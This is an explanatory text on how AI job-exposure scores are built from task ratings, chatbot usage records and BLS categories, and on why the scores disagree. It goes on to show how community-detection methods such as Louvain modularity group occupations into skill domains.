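Nothing about the clerk's work differs between the rows. The weight expresses a guess about how soon useful software will exist and how much it will cost to build, and a map maker who downloads one column of scores accepts that guess. Eloundou and colleagues got very different totals from the three weights. According to the human raters, 2.3% of occupations had at least half of their tasks exposed with a weight of 0, 21.6% with a weight of 0.5 and 47.3% with a weight of 1. (The last figure resembles Frey and Osborne's 47% only by coincidence. It is a share of occupations, not of workers, and it concerns time savings and not full automation.)

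The score also depends on how the tasks are weighted. In most of their analysis, Eloundou and colleagues gave O*NET's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. If the clerk's four E1 tasks are core and the other six are supplemental, the middle score rises from 0.55 to 0.68. If the reverse is true, it falls to 0.44 and the clerk's job is marked green.

None of these versions weights tasks by the hours they take. Eloundou and colleagues mention as a curious result that barbers have reasonably high exposure, although cutting hair is clearly most of the job. They also tried weighting tasks by importance and report that their findings didn't change much.

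The clerk's score of 0.40 means that AI could at least halve the time that four of the ten tasks take. If all ten tasks take equally long, that would save at least a fifth of the working week, and the clerk would still be involved in every task. The score is also easy to mistake for the share of work that AI could take over, which it does not measure.

People and GPT-4, one of OpenAI's LLMs, each applied the rubric. The human raters were the researchers themselves and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, so they knew the technology better than they knew the occupations. They labeled about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 labeled about 14%. The two agreed on whether a task was directly exposed in 80.8% of cases, not much more than the 75% or so expected if both had assigned labels at random at those rates. The correlation between their labels was only 0.22, compared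 with 0.59 for the middle score.

GPT-4's answers also depended on the wording of the rubric. Its middle scores for individual tasks matched only 76% of the time across two slightly different versions. The choice of model matters too. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Exposure Scores* that average exposure differed 3.6-fold when other researchers repeated the exercise with newer models.

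### Scores from records of use

The scores so far depend on someone's judgement of what AI could do. AI companies can also look at what people use their systems for. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this in *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). They built an observed-use measure from conversations on the Claude website and requests that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically. An AI system matched this use to O*NET's tasks.

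Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if there is enough work-related use of Claude for it and Eloundou and colleagues rated it as at least partly exposed. They give full weight to automated use, where Claude does the task, and half weight to use where a person works with Claude on it. To score an occupation, they average across its tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

A hypothetical clerk spends 60% of the week entering records, 20% writing letters and 20% filing paper. If people use Claude to automate record entry, collaborate with it on letters and don't use it for filing, the clerk's score is (0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.7. Unlike the score from Eloundou and colleagues, this one weights each task by the time spent on it.

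Anthropic describes the result as a measure of "displacement risk", although it contains no information about dismissals or hiring.

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) sampled about 200,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They drew half at random and half from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They matched the conversations to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and apply across occupations.

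For each conversation, the researchers separated what the user wanted to achieve from what the AI did. If someone asks how to mend a leaking tap, for example, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is an explanation. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, summarised both, and the researchers ranked all the activities by how similar they were to the summaries. GPT-4o then classified which activities on the ranked list matched. On average, a conversation had about three matching activities on the user's side and six on the AI's.

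Matching a conversation to an activity takes judgement. Two people who labelled the same conversations had an agreement score of about 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score between people and the automated system was about 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this moderate agreement to unclear boundaries between the activities.

They then calculated a score for the user's side of the conversations:

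a(i) = sum over activities j of [c(j) × s(j) × w(i, j)], counting only activities with f(j) ≥ 0.0005

Here f(j) is activity j's share of all use, c(j) is how often the AI completed the user's task, s(j) is the scope, or how often the AI could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and w(i, j) is how important the activity is in occupation i. Suppose an occupation has only two activities above the threshold. The first has a weight of 0.5, a completion rate of 0.9 and a scope of 0.6, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.27. The second has a weight of 0.3, a completion rate of 0.8 and a scope of 0.5, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12. Activities below the threshold add nothing, so the occupation's score is 0.39.

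The researchers calculated a second score the same way for the AI's side, adjusted it for physical tasks that a text-based system can't carry out, and averaged the two scores. They chose the 0.05% threshold so that as few occupations as possible would have none or all of their activities covered. A different threshold would change the scores considerably but leave the order of occupations much the same, so they recommend using the scores mainly for comparisons.

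Microsoft and Anthropic inferred occupations from the subjects of recorded conversations, without observing workers in those occupations. A pensioner who asks Copilot to improve a letter to the council can therefore raise the scores of occupations that involve writing. Anthropic counts only work-related use, but if a nurse uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet at work, that may still be credited to a task in another occupation.

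The opposite error is just as likely. If bookkeepers use AI that is built into their accounting software and runs on another company's model, neither set of records includes that use. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. They think the rating is right and say use may lag behind capability because of legal limits, software requirements and the need for human checks. A low observed-use score may therefore mean that AI can't do the work, that nobody has tried it yet or that people do it with another product.

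### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published exposure categories to accompany its employment projections. The categories combine five existing measures, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Two are the observed-use measures from Anthropic and Microsoft. The other three are theoretical: the 2021 score from Felten and colleagues, the scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and one from *Generative AI and Firm Values* by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang. Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, apply Eloundou and colleagues' framework to O*NET's tasks, with half weight for tasks that need added software.

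Since the five measures have different units, BLS converts each one into percentile ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. If five occupations score 10, 20, 20, 60 and 61, their ranks are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. The ranks keep the order of the scores but not the distances between them, so the occupations scoring 60 and 61 are a fifth of the scale apart in rank even though their scores are almost equal.

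Eloundou and colleagues published six scores, one for each combination of three software weights and two sets of raters. BLS ranks the occupations on all six and takes the median so that the six scores count as a single measure.

BLS lacked data on at least one of the five measures for 75 of the 831 occupations it covers. It imputed the missing values, 211 of 4,155, from each occupation's ranks on the available measures and its broad occupational group. On average, these 75 occupations were missing nearly three of their five values, so their categories depend heavily on how similar occupations scored.

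BLS then calculates two medians for each occupation, one for the theoretical measures and one for the observed ones. Suppose data-entry clerks have theoretical ranks of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 and observed ranks of 0.80 and 0.98. Their medians are 0.85 and 0.89. With only two observed measures, the median is the same as the average, so one unusual value can shift it a lot. If the 0.98 were 0.60 instead, the observed median would drop to 0.70. The theoretical median would stay at 0.85 even if the 0.70 fell to zero.

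Each occupation's two medians give its position on a plane. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby points into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high. The boundaries depend on where all the points lie, so there is no fixed score at which an occupation becomes "very high".

Combining five measures makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but they aren't all independent. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same framework as Eloundou and colleagues, and Anthropic used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to decide which tasks could count. An error in that framework could therefore affect three of the five measures. Taking the median of the three theoretical measures would do little to correct the error, because when two of the three are close together, the median can't be far from them.

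The categories are also relative. They can show, for example, that data-entry clerks are more exposed than most occupations, but not how much of a clerk's work AI could do. If every occupation's exposure doubled, the ranks and categories would stay the same. Some occupations would be rated "very high" even if AI were of little use to anyone.

BLS is unusually explicit about how people shouldn't use its categories. It says that a category is not:

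- a forecast of employment growth or decline
- a wage forecast
- an estimate of the probability that employers will adopt AI
- an estimate of how many workers AI will replace
- a productivity forecast.

It adds that the categories don't distinguish between automating work and helping people do it. Employment in a "very high" occupation won't necessarily fall, and a "low" occupation isn't necessarily safe from future technology.

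BLS also lists weaknesses in the data. All five measures treat an occupation as a collection of separate tasks, activities or abilities, without considering whether the rest depend on one of them. Most leave out AI that generates images or video, and the observed-use measures may overrepresent early adopters. The theoretical measures are older than the publication date suggests, because they assume the AI capabilities available by mid-2023 at the latest.

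## Which occupations come out most at risk, and do the scores agree?

Computer programmers, customer service representatives and data-entry keyers have the highest scores on Anthropic's observed-use measure. Nearly all recent rankings put desk jobs above manual ones, but they differ on which desk jobs are most exposed and how many workers hold them.

### The top and bottom of the rankings

Anthropic's scores run from 0 to 0.745. *The AI Skills Shift* (Jadhav and Danve, 2026) lists the five highest, which the table shows next to Frey and Osborne's probabilities of computerisation.

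| Occupation | Anthropic's score (2026) | Frey and Osborne's probability (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.745 | 0.48 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.701 | 0.55 |
| Data-entry keyers | 0.671 | 0.99 |
| Medical records specialists | 0.667 | 0.91 |
| Market research analysts | 0.648 | 0.61 |

The columns measure different things, so a 0.7 in one doesn't mean the same as a 0.7 in the other. By Frey and Osborne's cut-off of 0.7, only the data-entry keyers and medical records staff were at high risk in 2013. The other three occupations were at medium risk.

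Few occupations score nearly as high as these five. The average across 756 occupations is 0.077, only 67 score above 0.30, and at least half score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. People in jobs that score zero may still use AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that a task counts only if it makes up at least 0.0025% of Claude's traffic, or about 100 queries, and that Eloundou and colleagues' ratings rule out about 44% of tasks.

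BLS doesn't rank occupations within its four categories. Its "very high" category contains 206 of 831 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed. More than 100 of the 206 have median pay of at least $75,000 a year, according to The News International's *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (2026). Plumbers are near the bottom of several rankings, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*.

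Felten and colleagues' ability-based score ranks different occupations highest, with managers, analysts and lawyers among the most exposed. Levanon points out that much professional work is at least as exposed as clerical work on both this score and Eloundou and colleagues'. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, gave lawyers about a 4% probability of automation.

### Why white-collar work moved up

Frey and Osborne gave their highest probabilities to a mix of office and manual jobs. Telemarketers, insurance underwriters, data-entry keyers, hand sewers and watch repairers all got 0.99, and restaurant cooks got 0.96. Clerical work was near the top from the start. In later scores, routine manual jobs have dropped to the bottom and analytical jobs have risen. The research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) describes the same shift across many indices, with older ones pointing to lower-paid workers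 in repetitive jobs and newer ones to "brain work".

The scores disagree partly because the technology has changed. Language models now write prose and computer code, so originality no longer protects a job as it did in Frey and Osborne's scores.

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, whereas Eloundou and colleagues later asked how many of its tasks AI could speed up. A programming job with client meetings every afternoon might be impossible to automate completely and still have a high exposure score.

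Most of the newer scores also leave out robots. The score for cooks drops from 0.96 to zero mainly because people don't use chatbots for physical tasks such as frying fish. The drop isn't evidence that kitchen machinery threatens cooks' jobs less than it did in 2013, so green on a map coloured by these scores means "little exposed to language models".

### High scores and large numbers of workers

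The jobs AI "hits hardest" can mean those with the highest scores or the high-scoring ones that employ the most people. Programmers have the highest score, but far more people work as customer service representatives. The US had about 2.6 million such representatives in May 2025, judging from official figures reported by the Daily Herald.

The score for customer service representatives has a large effect on the totals. The investment firm Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026) counts 5.8 million workers in occupations that score 0.5 or more on Anthropic's measure. Customer service representatives must make up roughly 45% of them. If their score fell from 0.70 to 0.49, the total would drop by nearly half, even with the other 755 occupations' scores unchanged.

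Those 5.8 million workers are only about 3% of the 170.3 million jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). Other scores give much larger totals. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the workers in occupations that score above 0.5 on the ratings Eloundou and colleagues got from GPT-4 in 2023. The total depends heavily on the weight for tasks that need added software:

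- With no credit, 5.5 million workers are in high-scoring jobs.
- With half credit, there are 36.2 million.
- With full credit, there are 74.1 million.

The ratings are the same in all three cases, so the weight alone makes a more than thirteenfold difference.

These workers are mostly well paid. With half credit, 34.2% of the best-paid fifth of workers work in occupations that score above 0.5, compared with 4.7% of the worst-paid fifth.

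### What the scores agree about

Researchers usually measure agreement between two scores by their correlation, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the 2023 GPT-4 scores and Anthropic's. Some of that agreement is built in, because Anthropic uses the 2023 ratings to decide which tasks can count. Among tasks that pass this filter, the 2023 ratings barely predict which ones people used Claude for. Given one task that people used Claude for and one that they didn't, the ratings put the first higher only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

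*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) suggests why. It scores tasks by how far AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Three AI models applied its rubric, which first screens out tasks that are too physical. Their scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, but this fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when only tasks that passed the screen counted.

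A high correlation between two exposure measures may mean only that both separate manual jobs from desk jobs. Suppose half of all jobs are manual and both measures give them zero. The other half are desk jobs, and each measure independently gives them random scores between 0.5 and 1. The overall correlation is then about 0.93, even though the measures don't agree at all about which desk jobs are more exposed.

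Rai argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the scores from Felten and colleagues and from Eloundou and colleagues largely measure how cognitive a job is. An older score by Webb, based on comparing the text of AI patents with task descriptions, is almost uncorrelated with either (0.03 and −0.03). According to Lund and colleagues, Frank and colleagues reviewed a decade of exposure measures and found that some were negatively correlated.

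The scores can disagree without one of them being wrong. Webb's score is based on patents, which cover industrial systems as well as chatbots, so it may measure a different technology. But anyone who colours a map of jobs by "AI risk" has to choose one of these scores, and the choice can change most of the colours.

### One rubric, several AI raters

Even with the same rubric, the scores can depend on which AI model applies it. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave Eloundou and colleagues' rubric and task descriptions to three newer models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, and compared the results with each other and with the original GPT-4 ratings. Agreement between models was as low as 57%. The 3.6-fold difference in average exposure that Lund and colleagues cite comes from this replication.

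In percentages, the average job's exposed share of tasks ranged from 14% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. The share of occupations at high risk varied even more, from 3% to 51%. (Yin's own summary, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives 14% to 51% as the share of highly exposed occupations. The paper's 3.6-fold difference in average exposure fits the university's version better.)

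Lund and colleagues report that the models disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that combine mental and physical work. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower, with similar gaps for advertising managers and chief executives. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, Claude was especially confident that AI could manage people, in jobs from chief executive to factory-floor supervisor. The models may have interpreted the tasks differently. A task description such as "supervise staff" covers both drawing up a rota, which is easy for a language model, and getting workers to follow it, which is harder.

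Exposure ratings for economists vary widely between models. The original GPT-4 ratings put their exposure at 10%, GPT-5's at just over 50% and Claude's at 80%. Under the cut-offs in Dawoud and colleagues' Egyptian map, whose scores also come from an AI rater, economists would be green, orange or red depending on the model.

Yin says that the models' rankings "barely correlate", but in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* the scores from three models from different companies had correlations of about 0.97 across 894 occupations. Differences between the rubrics probably explain much of this gap. Yin's summary refers to "direct exposure", which suggests that tasks needing added software got no credit. Mouchel and colleagues found that rankings are much less stable under that rule. Their own index had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 scores when tasks needing added software got half credit, but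 only 0.54 when they got none. The rubric in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also has the physical screen, which raises the correlation by giving every model the same reason to score manual tasks at zero.

The choice of rater can also change conclusions about employment. Yin and colleagues found a significant negative relationship between exposure and employment across US counties when they used one model's scores, but a positive, non-significant relationship when they used another's. They recommend that anyone using AI-generated scores report results from several models.

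Measures of actual use have the same weakness, because they depend on which AI platform's conversations the researchers have. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), Yin and Ogut found that switching the platform behind a measure could shift estimates of employment effects by 42% to 93%.

### Scoring from evidence

AI raters usually get a task description and a rubric, and answer from what they learned in training. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argue that this isn't good enough for numbers that governments use. They want reproducible scores, backed by cited outside evidence and reasons that readers can inspect.

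One test changed only the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of tasks, but for under 1.6% when the models also got relevant news reports, research abstracts and facts about the workplace. Where the answers with and without this evidence disagreed, both human and AI judges preferred the one that used it in over 72% of cases.

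The first result shows that evidence makes the labels more consistent, although a consistent label can still be wrong. The preferences are weaker support, because an answer that cites sources may simply look more convincing. In their November 2026 paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the same researchers chose not to treat such comparisons as evidence, because they had hand-picked the tasks.

The November paper presents an open index that anyone can recalculate. Seven AI models rated all 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks in O\*NET, once with context and once without. The context included:

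- up to five passages from news reports and research abstracts
- six facts about the occupation, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion
- an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on whichever part takes up most of the time.

The researchers then combined the ratings in two ways. One was a plain average. The other was a weighted average, with weights chosen to bring the result as close as possible to recorded use of Claude. This gave four versions of the index, which put very different numbers of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5:

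| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 69.0 million | 39.0 million |
| Fitted to Claude use | 49.9 million | 30.1 million |

Context cut the total by 30 million workers in the first row and by nearly 20 million in the second. It made much less difference to how occupations ranked. All four versions had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with Anthropic's scores, and so did the 2023 ratings. The versions without context were slightly better at separating tasks that people used Claude for from those they didn't. So the case for scoring from evidence is stronger for estimating how exposed a job is than for ranking jobs by exposure.

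Fitting the index to Claude use gave about half the weight to the model with the lowest ratings, because people had used Claude for only about 8% of the tasks. The fitted index scores only 0.5% of the worst-paid fifth of workers above 0.5, compared with 38.4% of the best-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the plain average for describing what AI can do, because the fitted version reflects who uses Claude.

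Some individual occupations moved a long way between the 2023 scores and the fitted index.

| Occupation | 2023 score | Fitted index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Scores fell most for jobs that depend on physical work or live interaction, and rose most for work with documents and data. The new scores aren't necessarily better. No outside experts checked the labels, and fairly small models rated what larger ones could do. The news and research articles also cover office work far more thoroughly than manual work.

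### Old scores and newer AI

All three theoretical scores in the BLS categories are out of date. None reflects AI newer than mid-2023, and one uses data from 2020, according to BLS. As of late 2026, AI agents can browse the web, operate office software and carry out long sequences of steps, far more than Eloundou and colleagues asked their raters to assume. Lund and colleagues put the best models 26% above GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That percentage can't be converted into a share of tasks, but it does show that the scores are based on much weaker AI.

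The November index scores some tasks higher than the 2023 scores did, but average exposure across occupations fell from 0.345 to 0.297 in the plain average with context. The new rubric assumes a 2026 agent that can use a worker's browser and office programs, so some tasks that needed special software in 2023 no longer do. Their scores double from 0.5 to 1, because tasks that need added software get only half credit. When given context, six of the seven models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had. The average still fell because they put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the classes that need added software or image capabilities, compared with GPT-4's 41%.

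The raters, the rubric and the supporting evidence all changed at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better AI, and it isn't evidence that AI became less capable of doing people's jobs. Yin and colleagues warn about the same problem when researchers rerun an old rubric with a new model, because a higher score could reflect progress in AI or just a more generous rater.

Old ratings affect newer measures too. Anthropic's measure scores a task as zero if the 2023 ratings class it as unexposed, even if people start using Claude for it. This has mattered little so far, since such tasks account for only 3% of the Claude use that Anthropic recorded. The measure will leave out more if people start to use AI for kinds of work that seemed out of reach in 2023.

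An outdated score can still be a good guide to current use. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4, the oldest of the four models Yin and colleagues compared, gave the scores closest to measured use. The newspaper suggests that scores from 2026 models may match use in 2028. This is plausible, because firms take years to adopt what AI can already do, but nobody can check it yet.

### Using US scores in other countries

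Most of these scores describe US occupations, so researchers elsewhere need a crosswalk between occupation codes to apply them to their own employment figures. The codes often don't match one to one. Suppose another country has a single code for two US occupations, payroll clerks and stock clerks, with invented scores of 0.7 and 0.3. A simple average gives the combined group 0.5. If 90% of that country's workers in the group do payroll, the correct figure is 0.66, and a map that used the simple average with a cut-off at 0.6 would show the whole group in the wrong colour.

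Researchers can avoid such guesses by keeping only the occupations that match cleanly, but then they lose the rest. Lund and colleagues cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who had to limit their study of chatbot use in Denmark to occupations with a clear match. In a UK study, Serôdio (2026) translated the US codes into British ones and had to assume that the matched occupations were equivalent.

Even a perfect crosswalk would carry over O\*NET's American descriptions of the work. A bookkeeper in a country where small shops keep paper accounts may do few of the tasks O\*NET lists for the job. Exposure also depends on how well AI handles the local language. O\*NET has no separate category for the data workers who label examples for AI systems, many of whom work in poorer countries. Mouchel and colleagues say that nobody has established whether their index applies outside the US.

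A better option is to score local descriptions of work. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) uses a survey in which British workers report their own tasks. AI models rate these tasks, and the researchers combine the ratings with each worker's answers. The resulting scores capture differences between people with the same job title as well as between countries. The method still relies on AI raters, so the researchers designed it to allow comparisons between several models and prompts.

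### Which parts of the ranking are stable

The most stable result is that desk work scores as more at risk than hands-on work. This appears in scores based on abilities, task ratings and records of use, and with both old and new AI raters. It is also the least surprising result, because all of these scores mostly concern software that handles language. The gap might not hold if robots improved as fast as language models have.

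The high ranking of routine clerical work is also fairly reliable. Data-entry keyers ranked near the top both when Frey and Osborne asked experts about machines in general and in Anthropic's records of what people do with one chatbot. These methods have little in common apart from O\*NET, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two models that apply the same rubric.

The order of professional and managerial jobs is much less reliable. Changing the rater or rubric can move accountants, economists, paralegals and chief executives from the middle of the ranking to the top, or back. If a map shows lawyers as more at risk than payroll clerks, the scoring method is probably the reason.

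Score levels are the least stable of all, which is a problem for maps that colour jobs by fixed cut-offs. A map maker could instead colour the top fifth of jobs red, whatever their scores. The colours would then stay the same if a rater scored every job twice as high but, like the BLS categories, they would show only relative exposure.

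## How do shared skills group occupations into domains?

In a job–job network, jobs with similar skills tend to form groups, such as office work or the building trades. Researchers find these groups with community detection, which divides a network into communities whose members have many links to each other and few to the rest of the network. If AI takes over skills that a whole community uses, a worker's job and the jobs most like it may all be at risk. Readers need to know how the groups were formed before drawing that conclusion.

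### Measuring how well a network divides

Suppose six jobs form two triangles. The data-entry clerk, the bookkeeper and the office manager all share skills with each other, and so do the electrician, the plumber and the site manager. One more edge joins the two managers, because both plan budgets. The natural split is into the two triangles, and modularity measures how good a split is:

Q = sum over communities c of [l(c)/L − (d(c)/2L)²]

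Here L is the number of edges in the network and l(c) is the number inside community c. Every edge has two ends, and d(c) is the number of ends at jobs in community c. If we joined the ends at random, a share of about (d(c)/2L)² of the edges would fall inside the community. Q subtracts this expected share from the actual share, l(c)/L, and adds up the differences over all communities.

The network has seven edges. Each triangle contains three of them and has seven ends, six from its own edges and one from the edge between the managers. The modularity is therefore:

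Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

Moving the office manager into the building group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six jobs in one community lowers it to zero. If the edges have weights, such as Jaccard similarities, the formula uses sums of weights instead of edge counts.

### The Louvain method

Finding the split with the highest modularity is too slow for large networks, because there are so many possible splits. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, proposed a shortcut now known as the Louvain method:

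1. Put every node in its own community.
2. Take each node in turn and calculate how much modularity would rise if it joined each neighbour's community. Move it to the one with the largest gain, or leave it where it is if no move would help.
3. Keep going through the nodes until no single move raises modularity.
4. Turn each community into one node, add up the edges between communities, and start again from step 2. Stop when nothing changes.

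In the example, suppose the method considers the clerk first. Joining the bookkeeper raises modularity by 0.10, while joining the office manager raises it by only 0.08, because the manager has more links and so a link with the clerk is more likely by chance. The clerk therefore joins the bookkeeper. The office manager then joins them both, which gains 0.16, compared with 0.05 for joining the site manager. The building triangle forms in the same way. Step 4 shrinks each triangle to a single node, and the method stops there because merging the two nodes would reduce Q to zero.

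The method divided a network of 118 million web pages in 152 minutes. It was still among the most popular methods 15 years later, according to a review by three of its inventors (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023, *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*). A newer variant called Leiden produces better-connected communities.

The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes. In early tests, Blondel and colleagues found that the order made little difference to the modularity. But two splits with nearly the same modularity can still put the same job in different communities.

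### Random networks can score well too

A high modularity doesn't prove that a network has real communities. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral showed in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* that networks with randomly placed edges can also have high modularity. By chance, some groups of nodes have more links among themselves than average, and there are so many ways to divide a network that a search will find a split that captures such groups. In a random network of 200 nodes with about four links each, a typical best split has seven groups with about 36 internal links each, compared with about eight per group if the split were made at random.

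They give an approximate formula for the modularity of a random network with S nodes and an average of k links per node:

Q ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/k)^(2/3)

For 200 nodes with four links each, this gives 0.54, well above the 0.36 of the two triangles. With 40 links each, it gives only 0.12. A modularity of 0.3 could therefore be good evidence of distinct domains in a dense job network but not in a sparse one.

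The usual check compares the score of the network's best split with the scores of the best splits of many randomly rewired copies, in which each node keeps its number of links. *When are networks truly modular?* recommends this comparison. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes measuring the gap between the real score and the average rewired score in standard deviations, but warns that the rewired scores don't follow a normal distribution, so the usual rules of thumb for significance may not apply.

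Job–job networks need a stricter check. If 50 jobs need spreadsheets, that one skill links every pair of them, which makes 1,225 edges. Such dense patches appear even if jobs get their skills at random. Rewiring the job–job edges destroys them, so the real network may seem unusually clustered when it isn't. It is safer to shuffle the skills among the jobs first and then link the jobs. Nordfors similarly shuffles each term among CVs 200 times, keeping its overall frequency the same, and counts two terms as connected only if they occur together more often than the shuffling would produce.

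### How many domains are there?

The number of communities depends partly on the method. Blondel and colleagues illustrate this with a ring of 30 groups of five nodes. Every node is linked to the others in its group, and a single edge joins each group to the next. The first pass of the Louvain method finds the 30 obvious communities, but the second merges them into 15 pairs because that raises modularity from about 0.876 to 0.888. In a large enough network, merging small groups raises modularity even when they are clearly distinct, so a small occupation such as piano tuning could disappear into a larger domain.

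Researchers can control this with a resolution parameter, γ (gamma), which multiplies the part of the formula that stands for chance:

Q = sum over communities c of [l(c)/L − γ(d(c)/2L)²]

The best split of the six jobs changes with γ.

| γ | Best split |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | All six jobs together |
| 1 | The two triangles |
| 3 | Clerk and bookkeeper; electrician and plumber; each manager alone |

None of these is the true number of domains. A low resolution is useful for studying office work as a whole, and a high one for helping a clerk find jobs that need similar skills. The number of groups varies just as much across published maps. Dawson and colleagues used a different clustering method on the 500 most common skills in Australian job adverts and got 13 clusters, while the studies below found two, 14 and 54 groups.

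### Two clusters of skills

The best-known result, from a 2018 study by Alabdulkareem, Frank and colleagues, is that workplace skills fall into two clusters, one social and cognitive and the other sensory and physical. Frank, one of the study's two lead authors, describes the result in more detail in a 2019 doctoral thesis, *The Complexity of the Future of Work*.

The researchers used O*NET's importance ratings for 161 skills, abilities and areas of knowledge in 672 occupations. They used revealed comparative advantage to decide which skills each occupation relied on. They then linked skills to each other instead of linking jobs. The weight of each link is the complementarity of the two skills:

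θ(s, s′) = n(s, s′) / max(n(s), n(s′))

Here n(s) is the number of occupations that rely on skill s, and n(s, s′) is the number that rely on both s and s′. If 40 occupations rely on negotiation, 50 on persuasion and 35 on both, the complementarity of the two skills is 35/50, or 0.7. Dividing by the larger count prevents a rare skill from scoring highly just because every job that needs it also needs a very common one.

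Complementarity doesn't explain why two skills go together. They might make a worker more productive in combination, or they might just be easy to learn at the same time.

The Louvain method divided the skills into two clusters, and the division was much clearer than in a random comparison. According to MIT Media Lab's *Skillscape*, a summary by the research team, the socio-cognitive cluster includes negotiation and mathematics, and the sensory-physical cluster includes manual dexterity and low-light vision.

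The researchers placed each occupation between the clusters by calculating the share of its total importance rating that came from socio-cognitive skills. Occupations with a larger socio-cognitive share tended to pay more (correlation 0.42). This is useful evidence that the clusters are meaningful, because the wage figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and weren't used to form them.

The cognitive share explained 15% of the variation in wages between occupations. Measures of routine work and of education explained about 12% each. Adding the cognitive share to a model that included routine work, education and the total of an occupation's skill ratings raised the variation explained from 42% to 49%. The two clusters therefore add some information about pay beyond the older measures, but not much.

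The study also followed 5,400 Americans who changed occupation between 2014 and 2015. People leaving very physical or very cognitive jobs tended to stay on their own side of the divide. Those leaving very physical jobs tended to move to jobs with a somewhat larger cognitive share, but the change was smaller than if they had picked new occupations at random. Those leaving very cognitive jobs also stayed closer to their old jobs' cognitive share than chance would predict. The new skills workers took on tended to be closely linked to the ones they already used.

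The researchers also concluded that workers whose jobs mix both kinds of skill are stuck in such jobs, but their evidence for this is weaker. They point out that employment peaks at a low, a middle and a high cognitive share, but the middle peak could just mean that the economy has many waiters and shop supervisors. In their own data on job changes, people who left mixed jobs changed their cognitive share by more than chance would predict. Frank also acknowledges that the analysis can't show whether the split between skills causes the split between high-paid and low-paid jobs or the other way round.

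Two clusters are too few to guide a career change. MIT Media Lab gives the example of civil engineers and doctors, who both do well-paid cognitive work but can't easily do each other's jobs. Both would fall in the cognitive cluster, so a worker choosing between them would need to know how specific skills are linked.

In a later chapter of the thesis, Frank clustered the occupations themselves. He linked more than 700 of them by the Jaccard similarity of their characteristic skills, and the Louvain method again found two communities, one cognitive and one physical. He also tested how well shared skills predict the number of workers who actually move between pairs of occupations. A model that gave each skill its own weight explained about 15% of the variation, and adding the number of people employed in each occupation raised this to 25%, leaving most of it unexplained.

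### Nesta's 14 skills-based sectors

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, made a much finer map. Kanders, Djumalieva and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping Career Causeways*, divided 2,942 ESCO occupations into 14 "skills-based sectors" and 54 sub-sectors. They measured the similarity of two occupations by averaging four comparisons:

- their essential skills
- their optional skills
- their broad types of work activity
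- their working conditions, such as time pressure or exposure to the weather.

The first three use ESCO. The fourth uses O*NET data, which the researchers transferred to ESCO occupations using their own crosswalk. They compared skills by the meanings of their descriptions.

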